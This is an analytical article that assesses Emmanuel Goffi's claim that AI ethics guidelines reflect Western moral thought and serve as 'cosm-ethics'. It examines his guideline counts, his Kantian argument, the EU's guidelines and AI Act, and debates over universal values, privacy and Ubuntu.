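# Emmanuel Goffi's critique of Western-centric AI ethics

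## Goffi's writings and the claim that AI guidelines come from the West

Emmanuel R. Goffi is a French ethicist who argues that the ethical principles governments and companies have written for artificial intelligence (AI) express Western moral thought, and that their authors wrongly present them as valid for everyone. He wants the search for a single universal code to stop. He also accuses many of the organizations that write these principles of using the language of ethics to win trust and protect their interests. Much of his case starts from a count of the documents, most of which come from Europe and North America.

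Goffi, born in 1971, came to AI ethics from the military. He served 27 years in the French Air Force and holds a doctorate in political science from Sciences Po in Paris, according to an author's note the think tank Beyond the Horizon published with one of his essays. His earlier books include a study of the French armies and morality (2011) and a reference work on aerial drones he coordinated (2013). He worked on the ethics of lethal autonomous weapons before turning to AI in general, according to a profile by the start-up programme Creative Destruction Lab (*Emmanuel Goffi*). He founded and directs the Global AI Ethics Institute in Paris with Aco Momcilovic. He also teaches at ISEP, a Paris engineering school, where he heads the department responsible for ethics and management training, according to undated profiles by the Geneva science-diplomacy foundation GESDA (*Emmanuel R. Goffi*)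 and the French news site Atlantico (*Emmanuel Goffi*).

Goffi criticises AI ethics guidelines, the non-binding texts in which governments, companies or other bodies state principles for developing and using AI. Examples include Google's "Our Principles", the European Union's *Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI* and the AI principles of Smart Dubai. Hagendorff (2019), in *The Ethics of AI Ethics*, describes such guidelines as principles and recommendations for harnessing the technology's disruptive potential. Under a typical guideline, developers should make their systems transparent, fair and safe.

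The dispute uses several terms from moral philosophy. Universalism is the view that some moral values or principles hold for people of every culture. Relativism is the view that moral judgements are valid only relative to a culture or standpoint, and that none is privileged over the others. Deontology, which philosophers associate with Immanuel Kant, grounds ethics in duties and rules. Consequentialism judges an action by its results. Virtue ethics, which goes back in Europe to Aristotle, asks what a person of good character would do. Goffi calls the last three theories "continental", by which he means Western. The label is odd because philosophers usually keep it for traditions such as phenomenology, and because the classic consequentialists, Jeremy Bentham and John Stuart Mill, were English.

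### The texts

Goffi first wrote about the theme in two 2019 essays for the Institut Sapiens, a French think tank. Both were titled *De l'éthique à la cosm-éthique*, which introduced *cosm-éthique* as his word for a narrative that uses ethical vocabulary without ethical reasoning. In October 2020 the institute published his *Géopolitique des éthiques de l'IA*, which is listed first among the selected publications in his University of Manitoba biography.

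In the January 2021 essay that Beyond the Horizon republished in English, Goffi questioned the project of a universal code, asking whether one tool for everyone is possible and whether it is widely wanted. He named traditions he thought the debate ignored, including Chinese, African and Islamic thought, and gave the first of the counts discussed below. Goffi's *Escaping the Western Cosm-Ethical Hegemony* (2021), published six months later in the *AI Ethics Journal*, is the longest statement of his case. It combined his complaints about Western dominance and cosm-ethics, and placed both in the context of an international race for AI. Goffi argued there that states that cannot match the United States or China in technology compete by writing norms instead, and the European Union is his chief example.

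In 2021, he also wrote *Ethical Assessment of AI Cannot Ignore Cultural Pluralism* with Louis Colin and Saïda Belouali, and he reused its phrase "tyranny of Western norms" in later work. *Too many norms kill norms*, written with Momcilovic the same year, is about the EU's "normative hemorrhage", a phrase from its subtitle.

Goffi and Momcilovic (2022), in *Respecting cultural diversity in ethics applied to AI*, added an argument from international law. They collected United Nations and UNESCO texts that protect cultural rights, including a 2001 UNESCO declaration that makes the defence of cultural diversity an "ethical imperative", and concluded that a single Western code would go against commitments states have already made. They also sketched an alternative in which groups of willing countries set their own standards and a neutral body mediates between them. Goffi's chapter *Teaching Ethics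 Applied to AI from a Cultural Standpoint* (2023) applied the critique to education and asked what an African ethics for AI would be. There, as elsewhere, he objects to the name "AI ethics" and prefers "ethics applied to AI". The most recent dated source that mentions him is SoDigital's *Conference Ethique et Gouvernance de l IA* (2024), a summary of a conference that also featured Global AI, a Swiss association founded in 2023 to give a voice to people who lack one in institutions.

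### The numbers

Goffi argues that Western bodies write most AI guidelines, though Westerners are a small part of humanity, so global governance based on these guidelines would leave out most people's ethical views. His main source for the Western share of guidelines is Jobin, Ienca and Vayena (2019), an ETH Zurich survey of 84 guidelines, but he has given five different figures for that share.

| Text | Western share | What lies behind it |
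|---|---|---|
| Beyond the Horizon, January 2021 | 53 of 84 (63%) | United States 20, United Kingdom 14, EU bodies and member states 19 |
| Goffi, July 2021 | 57 of 84 (68%) | The same, with Canada, Australia and apparently Iceland and Norway |
| Goffi, July 2021 | 82% | A figure credited to the AI Ethics Lab, without a number of documents |
| Goffi, July 2021 | 70% | An overall figure, without a calculation |
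| Goffi and Momcilovic, 2022 | "around 60%" | Jobin and colleagues, and a Berkman Klein Center study of 36 documents |

The two figures that can be recomputed are right. They differ because "the West" included more countries in July than in January. Goffi names Australia and Canada as additions, which brings the total to 55 documents, and among the remaining countries only Iceland and Norway could plausibly account for the other two needed to reach 57. The rest of the 84 are eight documents from Asian countries (four from Japan and one each from South Korea, Singapore, India and the United Arab Emirates) and 19 from international bodies or issuers without a clear country. Without those 19, the West accounts for 57 of 65, or 88%. The 68% figure is therefore cautious, especially since the 19 include a statement by the G7 leaders and another by European and North American radiology societies.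 A share of 82% is not unreasonable either, but it depends on how international organisations are counted, which Goffi does not explain.

A much larger number in the same texts is a mistake. In January 2021 Goffi wrote that the Zurich team had found 1,180 codes "pertaining to ethical principles". By July this had become 1,080 documents. In the survey, a "code" is a label that a researcher attaches to a passage while reading. One member of the team attached 3,457 such labels to the 84 documents, and 1,180 of them concerned ethical principles, about 14 per document. Goffi appears to have mistaken these labels for codes of conduct.

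The error doesn't affect the Western share, but it does inflate a second complaint of his, that there are now too many guidelines to form a coherent set or for any consumer to read before choosing a product. That complaint is still fair, though less dramatic, when based on two sounder totals he also cites, 126 initiatives in a 2020 book by Yannick Meneceur and 166 in an inventory by the organisation AlgorithmWatch.

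How the Zurich team found its documents matters more for Goffi's purpose. Jobin and colleagues found 27 documents through four web pages that collect links to guidelines. They found 28 more by searching Google for six English phrases, such as "AI principles" and "ethical AI". The reference lists of those documents led to another 17, and the team added 12 that appeared before it stopped on 23 April 2019. It kept only texts in English, German, French, Italian or Greek, so guidelines available only in Chinese, Japanese or Arabic were excluded. The team warned that language may have skewed the collection towards English.

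None of the 84 documents comes from China, which shows what such a search can miss. One reason is timing. *Stimuli from selected non-Western approaches to AI ethics* (Ziesche, 2023) describes eight principles endorsed by a Chinese national committee on AI governance, but the English version it cites dates from June 2019, two months after the Zurich team had finished. The other reason is the form of Chinese rules. *Decolonizing the 'Ethics of AI'* (Piedra, 2023) contrasts the Western preference for voluntary recommendations with China's preference for plans and law, and reports that 19 Chinese municipalities drew up 26 strategies and policies of their own within two years of the 2017 national AI plan. A search for "AI principles" is a poor way to find those. Goffi's remark that China is "almost absent from the normative production" is therefore true of ethics guidelines in European languages,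 but much less true of norms in general.

Thirty more non-Western documents would have brought the West's 57 down to half of the total, but a later and bigger review suggests that the bias did not overturn the result. For *Worldwide AI Ethics* (2022), Corrêa, Galvão and colleagues gathered 200 documents from 37 countries. The team, mostly based at a university in Porto Alegre, Brazil, merged two public inventories and searched further in English, Portuguese, French, German and Spanish. Western Europe accounts for 63 of the documents, the United States for 58 and Canada for 11, a total of 132, or 66%. China has 11, Japan 8 and all of Latin America 7. According to the team, South America, Africa and Oceania together account for less than 4.5%.

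One of the two inventories it used was AlgorithmWatch's. Ziesche counted 167 guidelines in that inventory, of which 15 came from Asia and one from Africa. The two reviews therefore draw on overlapping material, and both leave out most Asian languages and anything governments and companies have written since 2022. Still, Goffi could cite two thirds with little risk of being corrected, and most of the figures he has used are close to that.

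His second premise compares the West's share of the documents with its share of the world's population. He writes that the West is barely more than 15% of humanity, while Africa (16%), China (19%) and India (17%) make up 52% and hardly figure among the authors. The countries behind his 57 documents had about 920 million inhabitants in 2021, nearer 12% of the world, so the gap is wider than he states.

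Population may not be the right measure, however. Corrêa and colleagues observe that guidelines come mostly from countries that develop AI and seldom from those that only use it. Piedra cites a similar concentration in research, where 86% of the papers at AI conferences in 2018 had authors from the United States and Canada, Europe or East Asia. If guidelines come from where the industry is, cultural ambition isn't needed to explain their distribution. Goffi's question about fairness still applies, because people who only use AI, or have it used on them, also have a stake in the rules. But he is rather quick to conclude from the small number of guidelines a country produces that its people's outlook has gone unheard. African states, for example, take part in UNESCO, which adopted a recommendation on AI ethics in 2021. Goffi and Momcilovic reply that UNESCO's universal membership does not make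 its committees representative, since diplomats tend to conform.

### Authorship, ideas and effects

Goffi draws conclusions about the content and power of AI guidelines from the claim that two thirds of them come from Western institutions. Even if that figure is right, it only shows who issued the guidelines, so his conclusions need separate evidence.

The count is a rough record even of authorship. In the review by Corrêa and colleagues, 132 of the 200 documents name no author, so the nationality recorded is that of an organisation. The Zurich list counts some issuers more than once, and nine of its 20 American entries come from only four: the AI Now Institute, with three, and IBM, Intel and Microsoft, with two each. The kind of issuer also differs by country. In the larger review, private companies wrote 24 of the 69 North American documents, while academic institutions wrote five of the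 11 Chinese ones. Some of what appears to be a Western view is therefore the view of technology companies. Goffi makes that complaint too, but it is separate from his complaint about the West.

Goffi holds that guidelines approach AI exclusively through the three Western theories, and that a simplified deontology prevails among them, but he offers no count to support this. Others have made similar criticisms. The Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers (IEEE), a professional body, wrote in its 2019 report *Ethically Aligned Design* of a "monopoly on ethics by Western ethical traditions", a line that Goffi quotes more than once. Ziesche warns of "digital neo-colonialism". Jobin and colleagues were more guarded, writing that richer countries shape the debate more than others and that this "raises concerns about neglecting local knowledge, cultural pluralism and global fairness". When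 Goffi reported that sentence in January 2021, he presented the concern as a finding, saying that richer countries were shaping the debate by neglecting these things.

The IEEE report weakens the inference from who issued a guideline to what ideas it contains. It is one of the 84 guidelines and comes from a body headquartered in the United States, but as Goffi acknowledges, it discusses Buddhist, Ubuntu and Shinto ethics (Ubuntu is a family of southern African ideas in which a person is a person through relations with others). Conversely, Ziesche notes that the eight Chinese principles look much like Western ones on paper, although he adds that the Chinese approach differs considerably in practice and has Confucian roots.

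Piedra traces the ideas more specifically to principlism, the method that Tom Beauchamp and James Childress developed for medical ethics in the United States. It settles moral problems by appeal to a short list of principles. For AI, the principles are respect for autonomy, prevention of harm, justice and explicability (the demand that people be able to understand how a system reaches its results). Following the bioethicist Søren Holm, Piedra argues that the medical version reflected American common morality, and he maintains that practically all AI guidelines repeat the pattern.

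The Zurich tallies partly support Piedra. Transparency, which in that study includes explicability, appears in 73 of the 84 documents, justice and fairness in 68, and the avoidance of harm in 60. But freedom and autonomy appear in only 34, and autonomy is the principle Piedra relies on most when he calls the guidelines individualist. He and Goffi also disagree about which ethical theory underlies the guidelines. Piedra finds a liberal and utilitarian ethics, and utilitarianism is a form of consequentialism, whereas Goffi finds a watered-down Kant. Since the two critics share a thesis but read rival theories into the same documents, the most likely explanation is that most of the documents contain little theory of any kind.

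Corrêa and colleagues judge most guidelines superficial and generic, and note that their non-binding character hinders them. Goffi repeats Hagendorff's conclusion that guidelines mostly do not influence the decisions of people who work on AI. This makes "hegemony" a doubtful description, because a document that developers in California ignore will not impose much on anyone in Nairobi. Goffi could respond that soft principles lead to hard law, and he does treat the EU's Artificial Intelligence Act as the latest product of the same urge to write norms. But he would then need evidence about legislation and market power, which counting guidelines cannot provide.

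AI systems can also spread values themselves, whatever the guidelines contain. In 2025 Julia Li, writing for the Institute for Ethics in Artificial Intelligence in Munich, reviewed this problem in large language models, the systems behind chatbots. Her main evidence is a 2024 study by Yan Tao and colleagues, who found that widely used models lean towards the values of English-speaking and European countries. Tao's team also tried "cultural prompting", which means specifying a cultural setting in the request, but the GPT models still leaned towards what the team calls self-expression values, such as support for gender equality. Li points out that someone who lets a model draft a message may convey attitudes that they do not hold, or that their readers will find out of place. This is closer to the influence Goffi fears than anything in the counts, since it reaches people who have never read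 a guideline. However, the study covers models from 2024 or earlier, which developers have since replaced several times. It also doesn't show that the guidelines are responsible, because a model can pick up such a lean from its training text, much of which is in English.

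## Cosm-ethics: the vocabulary of ethics without the reasoning

Goffi's other main complaint is that many AI guidelines contain no ethics at all. This complaint would apply even if every continent produced an equal share of them. He calls the problem cosm-ethics, a play on "cosmetics", because people apply ethical words to a technology as they would apply make-up to a face.

The definition of cosm-ethics varies from text to text. In his 2021 paper, Goffi says that it lacks ethical reasoning and aims at marketing and investment. In *Ethics and Artificial Intelligence*, an undated text for aivancity, a Paris school where he taught, he calls it a communication tool for "disguising a disturbing reality". By 2022, Goffi and Momcilovic were describing it as rhetoric that reassures users by building trust artificially. The missing reasoning is a property of the text, while the other elements concern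 what the people behind it want and what they are hiding.

If cosm-ethics just means using the vocabulary of ethics without the reasoning, it differs from ethics washing, which means professing ethical commitments in order to look good or avoid regulation. The German philosopher Thomas Metzinger, whom Goffi often quotes, uses "ethics washing" narrowly. According to AlgorithmWatch's *No red lines*, he means that companies take part in ethical debate to postpone or prevent legal regulation. In that sense, even a well-argued ethics would be ethics washing if a company had paid for it to gain time, whereas someone with no ulterior motive could produce cosm-ethics. But Goffi doesn't keep the terms distinct. In a May 2021 commentary, Goffi and Momcilovic gave "ethics washing or cosm-ethics" as two names for using ethics to escape constraining laws, and with that meaning the new term adds little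 to the old one.

It also doesn't allow for ethics that is sincere but shallow, which is probably common. A committee can write that AI should be fair, believe it, and never ask what fairness requires. Romele (2024), in *« Éthique de l'intelligence artificielle » comme signifiant flottant*, suggests that "AI ethics" is a floating signifier, the political theorist Ernesto Laclau's name for a term so loosely tied to any meaning that rival groups can each give it their own. This would explain much empty language without assuming that anyone meant to deceive.

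Whether a document is cosm-ethics therefore depends on which part of the definition one applies. A reader can check the reasoning from the text alone. Does it define fairness rather than just praise it? Does it tell a developer what to do when fairness and privacy conflict, as when a company can test for racial bias only by collecting data on race? Would any real product fail its standard? If the answers are all no, the document lacks ethical reasoning, whatever its authors intended. Judging the motive requires outside evidence, such as drafts, records of who asked for which deletion, or what the organisation did once a principle began to cost it money. Goffi rarely offers such evidence. Instead, he infers the motive from who sets the standards, writing that since public authorities and companies set most of them, it "seems obvious" that the standards serve specific purposes.

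The effects of guidelines are a poor guide to sincerity too. An important part of Hagendorff's evidence that guidelines rarely change decisions is a 2018 experiment by Andrew McNamara and colleagues, who gave software-related ethical dilemmas to 63 students and 105 professional developers. Those who had seen the code of ethics of the Association for Computing Machinery, a professional body, did not decide differently from those who had not. The experiment tested brief exposure to one code, so it reveals little about a guideline that a company has built into its product reviews. Nor is failure a sign of insincerity, since people often break sincere resolutions. Goffi could reply that cosm-ethics, like make-up, is meant for onlookers, so one would expect it to change what customers believe but not what engineers do. But then he would need evidence that guidelines make the public more trusting,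 and he gives none.

### The argument from Kant

Goffi's philosophical case against the guidelines rests on Kant. His 2021 paper turns the complaint about simplified deontology into an argument with roughly these steps:

1. In deontology, a person starts from a maxim, the rule on which they propose to act, and tests whether everyone could act on it.
2. AI guidelines work the other way round. Public authorities and companies write the principles and hand them down to everybody else.
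3. For Kant, an action that merely conforms to duty has no moral worth. Only an action done *from* duty, on a maxim the agent has freely chosen, has any.
4. So following norms that third parties have set has no moral worth.
5. So applying AI standards makes neither an action nor an AI system ethically acceptable.

Goffi reports the distinction in the third step correctly. It comes from Kant's *Groundwork of the Metaphysics of Morals* (1785), where Kant illustrates it with a shopkeeper who charges an inexperienced customer the same price as everyone else because honesty is good for business. The shopkeeper deserves no moral credit, because moral worth is about the agent's motive. But Kant does not conclude that the fair price was unacceptable. Permissibility is about the act, and overcharging the customer would plainly have been wrong.

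The conclusion therefore doesn't follow. Suppose a bank audits its lending software for racial bias only because a guideline requires it. Kant would give the bank no moral credit, but the audit may still be what the bank ought to do. The software has no motive of the kind Kant was assessing, so it can't be judged on moral worth. Whether it is acceptable depends on how it treats applicants.

The fourth step is also doubtful. A developer who reads someone else's rule on privacy, thinks it over and agrees with it can act from duty, because Kantian autonomy requires her to endorse the principle through her own reason, not to have invented it. Kant thought that ordinary people already knew most of their duties. In *The Metaphysics of Morals* (1797), he also set out a separate doctrine of right, which covers laws that a state may enforce and that require only outward compliance. If AI regulation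 fits anywhere in Kant's philosophy, it falls under this doctrine.

A company can follow a guideline to the letter and still do wrong, because the guideline may be mistaken or may leave out the harm that the company's product causes. This weaker claim is worth making to anyone who treats ethics as a checklist, but it does not depend on Kant.

Goffi's use of Kant is also hard to reconcile with his denial that universal values exist. The test in the first step is whether a maxim could become a law for everyone, and Kant thought the moral law bound all rational beings, whatever their culture. Goffi could answer that he is only holding the guidelines' writers to a standard they profess. That is a legitimate way to argue, but the EU's experts, for instance, derived their principles from fundamental rights in European law and did not claim to be applying Kant. A similar difficulty arises at the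 end of Goffi and Momcilovic's commentary, where they recommend that Europe balance "real deontology and consequentialism, in the framework of virtuous behaviors". These are the same three theories whose monopoly Goffi deplores, although he might say that Europeans are entitled to use them in Europe.

He also draws, less heavily, on Michel Foucault and J. L. Austin. Foucault's term "governmentality" refers to the ways in which the conduct of individuals or groups can be directed. Goffi uses it to suggest that the language of trustworthy AI steers people towards accepting the technology without anyone having to force them. Austin's term "performative" refers to an utterance that does something instead of describing it, as when a registrar pronounces two people married. Goffi argues that putting "ethical" in front of "AI" is supposed to make the AI ethical.

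Austin fits Goffi's argument less well than Foucault does. A performative works only when the speaker has the standing to perform it, and nobody has the standing to make a system ethical by announcing it. Goffi is describing an effect on the audience, who come to trust the product, and Austin distinguished such effects from what a speaker does *in* speaking. In the sentence Goffi quotes, Austin reports a different idea, that ethical propositions in general may serve to express emotion or influence conduct. If so, this is as true of Goffi's moral claims as of the Commission's.

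### The European Union as the main example

Goffi calls the European Union a norm entrepreneur, meaning an actor that promotes new norms and tries to get others to adopt them. He reads three documents together. In its 2018 strategy, *Artificial Intelligence for Europe*, the European Commission wrote that to be competitive the EU had to ensure "the take-up of AI technology across its economy". In April 2019 an expert group the Commission had appointed published the *Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI*. They contain seven requirements:

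- human agency and oversight
- technical robustness and safety
- privacy and data governance
- transparency
- diversity, non-discrimination and fairness
- societal and environmental well-being
- accountability

In its 2020 White Paper, the Commission proposed an "ecosystem of trust" and said that Europe was well placed to benefit from AI as both a producer and a user.

Goffi picks out one sentence of the guidelines, which calls trustworthiness "a prerequisite for people and societies to develop, deploy and use AI systems". He thinks it reveals an economic motive when read alongside the strategy. People will not use AI they distrust, and Europe cannot compete unless they use it, so Europe needs them to trust it. He objects that the EU presents trustworthiness as a duty when it is a means to competitiveness, "hiding" a concern with results behind deontological language. He does not object to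 the EU's wanting to profit from AI.

Goffi has little evidence that the EU hid its economic aims, because every passage he quotes comes from a document the EU itself published. The Commission also stated its economic and ethical aims together. According to AIhub's *EU artificial intelligence ethics checklist ready for testing as new policy recommendations* (2019), it was promoting cooperation on AI to "boost its competitiveness and ensure trust based on EU values". A principle can be both sincere and useful. Food hygiene rules, for example, protect diners and keep restaurants in business. To show that trust is *only* a means, Goffi needs cases where ethics and competitiveness conflicted and the EU chose competitiveness.

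Goffi's own label for the EU, "moral crusader", complicates the charge further. The term comes from the sociologist Howard Becker, who used it in *Outsiders* (1963) for reformers who campaign for new rules. Becker's crusaders typically believe that their reforms will benefit the people they want to change, which is hard to reconcile with a cynical marketing exercise. But Becker also noticed that crusades attract backers with less elevated motives, such as industrialists who favoured Prohibition because they wanted more manageable workers. A crusade led by sincere believers and supported by people with other interests may be the fairest version of what Goffi has in mind. In their May 2021 commentary, he and Momcilovic left the EU's sincerity as an open question, but the paper published that July treats it as settled.

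The best evidence about motive comes from Metzinger, because he was a member of the expert group. In *AI at the service of society*, a set of slides from March 2019, he counted 23 company representatives among the group's 52 experts, with 19 from academia and 10 from civil society. Only four of the 52 were philosophers. When the guidelines appeared, he published an article calling trustworthy AI "a marketing narrative invented by industry, a bedtime story for tomorrow's customers", a line Goffi uses repeatedly. In extracts that the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre republished, he also called the idea "conceptual nonsense", arguing that only people can be trustworthy. Häggström (2019), in *The European Commission's Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI*, shared his disappointment. The two had worked on passages that were left out of the final guidelines.

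This supports Goffi, but he leaves out the other half of Metzinger's verdict. In *Ethics washing made in Europe*, Metzinger called the guidelines a compromise he was not proud of and "nevertheless the best in the world on the subject". Pressure also came from academics as well as industry. AlgorithmWatch reports that two of them, Virginia Dignum and Luciano Floridi, threatened to withdraw if the document kept concerns about long-term risks, such as artificial consciousness. Metzinger thought the guidelines were too weak and had hoped for "red lines", uses of AI that Europe would rule out, whereas Goffi thinks Europe already issues too many norms.

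Goffi also writes, incorrectly, that the misuse of ethics led Metzinger to leave the expert group. Metzinger calls himself a current member in his 2019 article. A year later, he and the philosopher Mark Coeckelbergh assessed the White Paper as members of the group in Tagesspiegel Background's *Europe needs more guts when it comes to AI ethics*, which the University of Mainz dates to 16 April 2020. Metzinger's website gives his membership as 2018 to 2020. The mistake may have come from the newspaper's introduction to the 2019 article, which said he "was" a member.

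In their 2020 article, Metzinger and Coeckelbergh praised the Commission for holding on to trustworthiness, but they found that it had purged the White Paper of any substantive ethical position. They wrote that ethics had first been a decoration for an investment strategy and was now gone, and they concluded that the group's few ethicists had been "nothing but a fig leaf". If they are right, the White Paper is a weak example of the cosm-ethics Goffi describes, because little ethics remained in it, even as decoration.

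The 2019 guidelines do better on reasoning than Goffi allows. Their assessment list goes beyond vocabulary by turning the requirements into questions for developers, though this is a modest sort of ethics. *Ethics Guidelines for AI*, a brief by the European policy think tank cep, found the list helpful but asked for concrete examples.

### From guidelines to law

Goffi directs his strongest criticism of the number of norms at Europe. He and Momcilovic describe companies "petrified" by a wall of meaningless words and certification agencies struggling to turn the texts into procedures. In the 2021 paper, he predicts that companies will ignore the norms, look for loopholes or move to places with looser rules.

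The worry is reasonable when applied to many voluntary codes. But the commentary treats codes and laws alike, and even counts the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's privacy law, among its "non-constraining tools". The GDPR is binding, with fines of up to 4% of a company's worldwide turnover. The commentary also accuses the EU of killing its own market with impenetrable rules, which is hard to reconcile with calling them non-constraining.

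The EU soon moved from ethics codes for AI to binding law. The Commission proposed the Artificial Intelligence Act in April 2021, and the EU adopted it in 2024. The Act sorts AI systems by risk and bans some uses, including social scoring (rating people by their behaviour), which had been among Metzinger's red lines. The ethics guidelines came before legislation, as some supporters had hoped, and failed to prevent it, if that was their purpose. In *Laying down the law on AI*, Access Now, a digital rights organisation with a member in the expert group, had backed the guidelines only as a first step. *New Regulation of the European Union on Artificial Intelligence*, a chapter published by Cambridge University Press, treats AI as a case in which the spread of ethical norms into domestic law can be traced.

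Goffi's prediction that Europe would compete by making rules has held up much better. According to a summary of one of his talks published by SoDigital, he argued that the EU uses the GDPR and the AI Act to impose conditions on anyone who wants access to its market. This is accurate, but any jurisdiction can set conditions for access to its market. The AI Act also binds European suppliers, and a company in Bangalore that sells nothing in Europe can usually ignore it. Goffi and Momcilovic come close to conceding this in 2022, when they cite the EU's regional regulation as an example of the local standards they would like to see elsewhere, a few pages after accusing it of "normative tyranny".

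The accusation would have more force if European rules spread to countries that had no part in making them. Commentators expected this from the start. Verfassungsblog's *Machines Learning the Rule of Law* (2021) noted the media attention to the "Brussels effect", by which EU laws become global standards. Barichella (2025), in a paper for the Jacques Delors Institute, still wrote of the Act's potential to become a global benchmark. The record so far is mixed. South Korea's AI law, in force since January 2026, resembles the European one in placing extra duties on "high-impact" systems, while Japan's 2025 law relies on voluntary cooperation and has no fines. The resemblance doesn't prove that South Korea copied the European law, and a legislature may copy a rule because it likes it, without anyone imposing it.

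Most of the AI Act's requirements for high-risk systems were to apply from August 2026. In November 2025 the Commission proposed postponing them to December 2027 for many systems and August 2028 for AI built into regulated products, citing unfinished technical standards and the burden on companies. This is the kind of case Goffi's argument needed in 2021, because protection and competitiveness conflict and the Commission compromises on protection. It also partly supports his complaint about complexity, although the burden here comes from binding law rather than from too many ethics codes.

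Mukherjee, reporting on a podcast interview Goffi gave after the Act became law, writes that Goffi finds it superficial and thinks technology outpaces rigid regulation. In 2021, Goffi had objected that flexible ethics served as a convenient substitute for law. It is unclear what kind of European rule he would accept as sincere, since he has now criticized both flexible rules and a rigid one.

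## Whether any ethical values are universal

Goffi's complaints about who writes AI guidelines, and why, do not rule out a universal code, because a Western company with mixed motives could still write down a principle that holds for everyone. He therefore makes a further claim, that there are no such principles to find. The argument takes up only a few lines of the 2021 paper, where Goffi reasons roughly as follows:

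1. Values are products of culture, which the Dutch social psychologist Geert Hofstede defined as "the collective programming of the mind" that distinguishes one group of people from another.
2. Cultures differ, and people build their ethics on the values of their own culture.
3. If everyone shared some values, nobody would have to struggle to agree on global rules for AI.
4. People do struggle to agree on them.
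5. So universal values, "in the strictest sense of the word", do not exist.
6. So Westerners who believe that their values are universal show "cultural arrogance", a phrase Goffi takes from the Moroccan futurist Mahdi Elmandjra.

The word "universal" can mean that everyone accepts a value, or that the value holds for everyone whether they accept it or not. Goffi's argument is about acceptance, which makes his conclusion almost trivially true, since somebody somewhere rejects any value one could name. But it doesn't refute a universalist who thinks slavery was wrong even in societies where nearly everybody approved of it. To do that, Goffi would have to show that a value can't be correct outside the culture that produced it, and pointing to the value's origin isn't enough. Decimal numerals came from India, but calculations done with them are correct everywhere. Ethics may well differ from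 arithmetic in this respect, but showing that it does requires a separate argument.

Hofstede's definition of culture picks out what distinguishes groups and leaves out what they have in common, so it doesn't show that no ethical values are universal. In the book Goffi cites, Hofstede also placed culture between an individual level of mental programming and a universal one. He put mostly inherited behaviour at the universal level, such as laughing, weeping and aggression, so he gives little support to the view that some ethical values are universal either.

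Goffi's argument is weakest where it infers from the struggle over norms that there are no shared values. People who share a value may rank it differently, disagree about the facts, or want somebody else to bear the burden. Governments that all want to avoid dangerous warming have argued for three decades over who should cut emissions. Goffi himself describes an AI race in which states use norms to gain an advantage, and such states would fight over the rules even if their values were identical. In a 2025 paper, Coeckelbergh likewise considers the main obstacles to a global AI ethics geopolitical.

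In his chapter on Africa in Corrigan, Asakipaam and colleagues' *AI Ethics in Higher Education* (2023), Goffi describes a continent of 54 countries, some 3,000 tribes and up to 2,000 languages. He admits that aiming for a single African voice is as disputable as aiming for Western universalism, but he is optimistic that Africans could reach a compromise, because the European Union managed one. His optimism raises a further doubt, because if differences on that scale need not prevent a shared African code, differences alone can't rule out a wider one.

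### Convergence and its limits

Goffi cites the Zurich survey of 84 guidelines to support his claim that universal values do not exist, but the survey could not have shown this. It found no principle common to all 84, but a guideline can omit a principle without rejecting it. The survey also found convergence on five principles, each of which appears in more than half of the documents: transparency, justice and fairness, non-maleficence (avoiding harm), responsibility, and privacy. Gwagwa, Kazim and Hilliard (2022) point out in *The role of the African value of Ubuntu in global AI inclusion* that the survey also found that the guidelines differ substantially on what the principles mean, why they matter, whom they bind and how to put them into practice.

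Most of the documents are Western, so they give little support to either universalists or Goffi. Their agreement on the five principles may show only that Western institutions share those values. Where the documents diverge, the disagreement is also largely among Western institutions, so differences between civilisations can't explain most of it.

In *Toward a Cultural Co-Genesis of AI Ethics*, Younas (2025) finds convergence on themes such as fairness, privacy, safety and accountability in a collection of over 100 frameworks, which includes texts from the Chinese companies Baidu and Tencent. However, Younas identified these themes through a personal reading of the collection's keywords and gives no tallies. Many of the frameworks also echo one another, which Younas takes as a sign of dialogue between cultures. Goffi would presumably take it as a sign that the rest of the world is copying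 the West.

Comparing a guideline with an older moral tradition avoids the problem of copying. Ammah, Lütge and colleagues (2024), in *AI4people*, compared the European framework AI4People with the moral tradition of the Ga, who live mainly in and around Accra in Ghana. The framework has five principles: beneficence (doing good), non-maleficence, justice, explicability and autonomy. Their account of Ga values relied largely on one text, the blessing from the ceremony in which a family first brings a newborn out into the yard. They matched "may we find water when we sink a well" with beneficence, "may it respect the world" with non-maleficence, and "may our circle be intact" with justice. They reported a high degree of overlap.

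This is weaker evidence than it sounds, because the team started from the European headings and looked for lines to put under them. A prayer for peace, water and long life would fit most ethical frameworks. For explicability, they used a wish that the child's kinsmen may be able to provide for it, which has little to do with explaining a decision. Lütge also co-authored the European framework. The mismatch the team found is more informative, because they were looking for a fit. AI4People gives individuals a right to decide for themselves, whereas the Ga, by the team's account, decide jointly or turn to their kinsmen for guidance.

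That is a real difference of the sort Goffi has in mind, though it may not be complete. Gwagwa and colleagues see common ground in the philosopher Polycarp Ikuenobe's idea of relational autonomy, in which the community helps a person freely choose what their own life plan requires.

### Privacy and human control

Privacy is Goffi's favourite example of a Western concern that passes for a universal one. He quotes the researcher Dorine van Norren, who wrote that Ubuntu "emphasizes transparency to group members, rather than individual privacy". From this he concludes that neither the need for privacy nor the way people understand it is universal.

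The quotation supports only the claim about understanding. Villagers who know everyone's business may still object when a foreign company collects their data. Another source Goffi quotes describes the African approach to privacy in terms of "collective rights", which would be pointless if nobody minded who knew what. The University of Cape Town's *Beyond a buzzword* (2025) describes similar proposals, in which a community governs its data as a shared resource and consent and privacy become matters of relationship. Privacy still looks like much the same value, but the group holds it as well as the individual.

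Different understandings of privacy matter in practice. Suppose a clinic's app records that a woman has HIV. Under a code of individual privacy, the clinic must ask her before it tells anyone. Under a code of openness to the group, her husband's family might have a claim to know. Agreeing that privacy is valuable won't settle the case, so Goffi is right that a one-word principle leaves open which code to follow. But the woman and her in-laws may disagree about that even though they belong to the same culture. And the constitution of South Africa, where Ubuntu has some of its deepest roots, guarantees everyone a right to privacy.

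It is also unclear how well Ubuntu represents African ethics as a whole. In *Ethics of AI in Africa*, Yilma (2025) considers whether Ubuntu could remedy the alleged "ethical colonialism" of Western AI ethics. Yilma finds it too vague to guide a developer and mostly limited to the south of the continent. Among the national AI strategies of Benin, Egypt, Ghana, Mauritius and Rwanda, only Benin's includes ideas close to Ubuntu, and it never uses the name. Egypt's 2023 charter interprets guidelines from UNESCO, the EU and the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, and its five principles are standard Western ones.

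Five strategies, all in English, are a small sample, and Yilma still wants Africans to define their own AI ethics. Goffi could argue that the Egyptian charter is a result of Western hegemony, but he would then need a way to distinguish a government that has submitted to Western principles from one that has read them and agreed.

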